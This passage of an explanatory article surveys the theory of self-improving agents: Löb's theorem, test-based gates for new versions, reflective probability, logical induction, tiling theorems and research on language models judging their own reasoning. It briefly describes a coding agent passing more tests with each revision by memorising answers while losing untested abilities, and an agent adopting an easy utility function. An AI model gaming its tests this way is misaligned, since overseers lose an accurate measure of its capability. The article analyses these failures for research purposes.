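Each approval uses up one assumption. Starting with a hundred assumptions would allow a hundred approvals before the program reached T₀, but each version would still prove less than the one before. The wholesaler might never need the lost theorems, since few orders depend on whether arithmetic is consistent, but the program needs them to approve further successors.

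This decline is not inevitable. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the tiling paper gives two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

### Tests instead of proofs

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to the whole approach on the grounds that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. A proof about the outside world also depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation based on the same assumptions. In practice, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Red Queen Gödel Machine keep the name of Schmidhuber's design but accept changes based on test results rather than proofs.

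Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that tests new versions of an agent can reach a verdict on every possible change and accept a version exactly when it is better. Their proof constructs a new version that first runs the gate on itself, then fails at its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The present agent always fails at this task, so the gate has either accepted a version that is no better or rejected an improvement.

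Adding randomness does not help. If a randomized gate gave the right verdict at least two times in three, a program could go through all the gate's possible coin tosses and take the more likely verdict. That program would be the perfect gate that the theorem rules out.

A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, so the theorem leaves cautious gates possible. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate that tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time can be exact, but only about the score within that time. They construct a chain of updates in which this limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. A coding agent could do something similar if each revision memorised one more test answer and lost an ability that the tests did not cover.

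### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Another response to Löb's theorem replaces proof with probability. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed one version in 2013 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted a function P that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P, and that satisfies a reflection principle:

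if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

P therefore describes its own probabilities with certainty to any finite precision, but not exactly. This gap prevents a paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that statement, which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5, and P does not settle whether P(G) is 0.5 or very slightly less.

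MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes this as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent formal language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. But according to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the argument shows only that a suitable P should exist and gives no way to compute it. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* also proves that P cannot both assign positive probability to its own coherence and satisfy a version of the reflection principle stated in P's own language.

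In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano applied a similar idea to programs that reason about one another. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with a probability above 0.5?", even when the program itself queries the oracle. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below the stated value, but may answer at random if they are equal. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, but no ordinary program can compute one.

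### A market in logical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method for assigning probabilities to sentences that a program's slow theorem prover has not yet settled. The method treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 per cent.

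Simulated traders look for mistakes in these prices. A trader that noticed that a sentence and its negation cost only 90 cents together could buy both and be sure of $1, without knowing which was true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can exploit it.

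On day n, the algorithm meets this criterion as follows:

1. It combines the first n traders on a list of all efficient ones. It runs each trader with every possible budget, and gives the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b).
2. It searches for prices at which this combination can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.
3. It publishes these prices as its probabilities.

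The combined gains can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the combination could too, because it contains a fixed share of that trader, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Suitable prices exist because each trader's order must change continuously with the price. If the combination buys a sentence below 60 cents and sells it above that price, it does neither at 60 cents. If a trader could jump from buying to selling, there might be no price at which the market balanced.

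The criterion also rules out the endless oscillation that can occur between a learner and its supervisor. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high on every cycle. Each price must therefore settle. Provable sentences settle at $1 and refutable ones at zero.

### Calibration in the long run

Garrabrant and colleagues call programs that meet the criterion "logical inductors". These programs are calibrated in the long run. For example, an inductor may assign probabilities to a list of sentences that a program can generate efficiently and the theorem prover will eventually settle. If the inductor keeps giving some of them probabilities near 80 per cent, and the share of those that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80 per cent.

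The share of true sentences need not approach a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list with clusters of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences, and so on. The sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute, so the right probability for each sentence is 50 per cent. But the latest cluster always makes up about nine-tenths of the list so far, so the share of true sentences keeps swinging. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the inductor will look well calibrated infinitely often. If the inductor learns enough of the earlier answers before each new prediction, its average bias shrinks to zero. Like the guarantee on interval coverage, these results concern averages and allow any particular prediction to be wrong.

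### Self-trust without proof

A logical inductor learns from experience to trust its axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor comes to assign high probability to the claim that no proof below a certain length contains a contradiction, even if that length grows each day as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general. It can still rely on its axioms in practice, without the proof of consistency that Gödel's theorem rules out.

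It also learns to trust its later beliefs. Let 𝟙(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Let S measure whether the inductor will later give φ a probability above p: it is 0 if the later probability is p or less, 1 if it is above p + δ, and rises steadily in between. The self-trust theorem is

E_now[𝟙(φ) × S] ≳ p × E_now[S]

Here E_now is the inductor's present expectation, and ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right by an amount that shrinks to zero as the days pass. Dividing by E_now[S] means, roughly, that if the inductor learned it would later assign φ a probability above 95 per cent, it would now assign φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent.

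The gradual threshold matters because of sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and the inductor should not defer to its later self, but with a sharp threshold the theorem would require it to defer.

The rough reading can also mislead when later confidence is unlikely. Suppose p is 0.95 and the shortfall is currently 0.01. If E_now[S] is 0.1, the left side is at least 0.085, so the present probability given later confidence is at least 85 per cent. If E_now[S] is 0.01, the theorem gives no guarantee yet.

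### What logical induction leaves out

All these results describe what happens eventually. No program can compute, for every provable sentence, a day by which the inductor will believe it, because that program could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time abysmal and do not intend the algorithm for practical use.

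The algorithm also doesn't choose actions. It doesn't decide which questions should get its computing time or which orders to place. The theorem establishes self-trust only for later beliefs of the same algorithm, so if a new version reasoned by a different method, the wholesaler's program would need separate evidence about that method before approving it.

### Tiling for agents that act

Demski and colleagues try to fill this gap. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property tiles if each version of an agent trusts later versions to keep it. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

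They first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy, a response to every possible observation, in advance. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on how its code works. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that behaves the same way without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this proof does not address the original problem, because an agent that has already chosen all its later actions does no later reasoning that it would need to trust.

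An agent that chooses one action at a time has to trust its other choices, and this can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an experimenter asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it should choose red, although pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent could gain by changing how it makes decisions.

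The tiling theorem for this kind of agent therefore assumes that such conflicts do not arise, that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent can judge the value of its best later action without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They hope to replace it with a version of logical induction, but an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for commitments. The extra conditions they propose are still conjectures.

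An agent must also have a reason to keep its goals. If it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, it can gain by adopting one that is easy to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) avoids this by having the agent judge the future by its present utility function and account for the effects of self-modification. Every optimal policy then leaves the agent essentially unmodified. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does so.

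### Existing is not the same as being reached

Proving that a self-endorsing state exists does not show that learning will lead to it. The buttons provide an example. Let g be the probability that an agent presses green, and let o = g/(1 − g) be the odds. If both presses follow the same habit, green earns 10g dollars on average and red earns 5(1 − g). Suppose each new version multiplies the odds of green by the ratio of these earnings, which is 2o. The rule is then

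o' = 2o²

One fixed point is o = 1/2, where the agent presses green a third of the time. Both buttons then earn $3.33 on average, so an agent that examines one choice at a time has no reason to change. But the distance from this point, measured in the logarithm of the odds, doubles with every version:

| Version | Chance of green, starting at 34% | Chance of green, starting at 33% |
|---|---|---|
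| 0 | 34.0% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 28.2% |
| 6 | 77.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.1% |

An agent that starts anywhere near the fixed point moves away from it, so the fixed point is reflectively stable in this limited sense but not dynamically stable. Always pressing red is stable in both ways, even though it earns only half of what the agent could earn. Changing a single press to green would earn nothing, and learning returns the agent to red after a small disturbance. Demski's recursive quantilizers need a good starting point for the same reason.

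The arguments for probabilistic reflection and reflective oracles prove only that suitable probability assignments and oracles exist. Logical induction gives a stronger result because its probabilities converge on their own, although nobody can say when. The tiling theorems show that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves, but not that training would produce such agents.

### Language models as judges of their own reasoning

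A language model can trust itself, in the nearest practical sense, if an answer it approves on review is probably right. The model that Zhou trained on its own verdicts fell far short of this standard, while a judge that solved each problem first came close. But only the judge could reason before answering, so the result is better evidence for the value of extra reasoning than for any special access the model has to its own thinking.

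*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews further failures. One method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text, stopped producing improvements after a few rounds. Some models failed to correct their errors even when told where the errors were. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that faulty reflection can reinforce a false belief. Some of these experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used much weaker models than today's, so they do not establish a permanent limit.

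Zhang and colleagues propose that a system must cross an "introspection threshold" to keep improving itself without people. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system crosses the equivalent threshold for self-improvement when it can simulate its own operation, compare the prediction with what happens, and use the difference to modify itself.

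A program can contain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress. It stores a template as data, and its instructions fill in the template with a copy of the template itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program can use such a description to simulate its own first T steps. But a program that simulates itself step by step cannot get the result sooner than it would by running, so it must still trust conclusions it has not yet reached.

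The threshold is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues prove several properties of their formal programs but do not show that any language model works like one. They judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that they partly monitor themselves without full access to their own workings. The researchers have no single measure of how close a model is to the threshold, and they do not claim that crossing it would guarantee improvement.

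The failures in their review could also have other causes, such as poor evaluators or the gradual loss of variety when models train on their own output. To separate the effect of poor evaluators from that of a lack of introspection, an experiment could give copies of one agent more or less accurate descriptions of their own code, independently vary the quality of the outside evaluator, and measure how long each copy kept improving. If better evaluators prolonged the improvement and better self-descriptions did not, the conjecture would lose much of its support.
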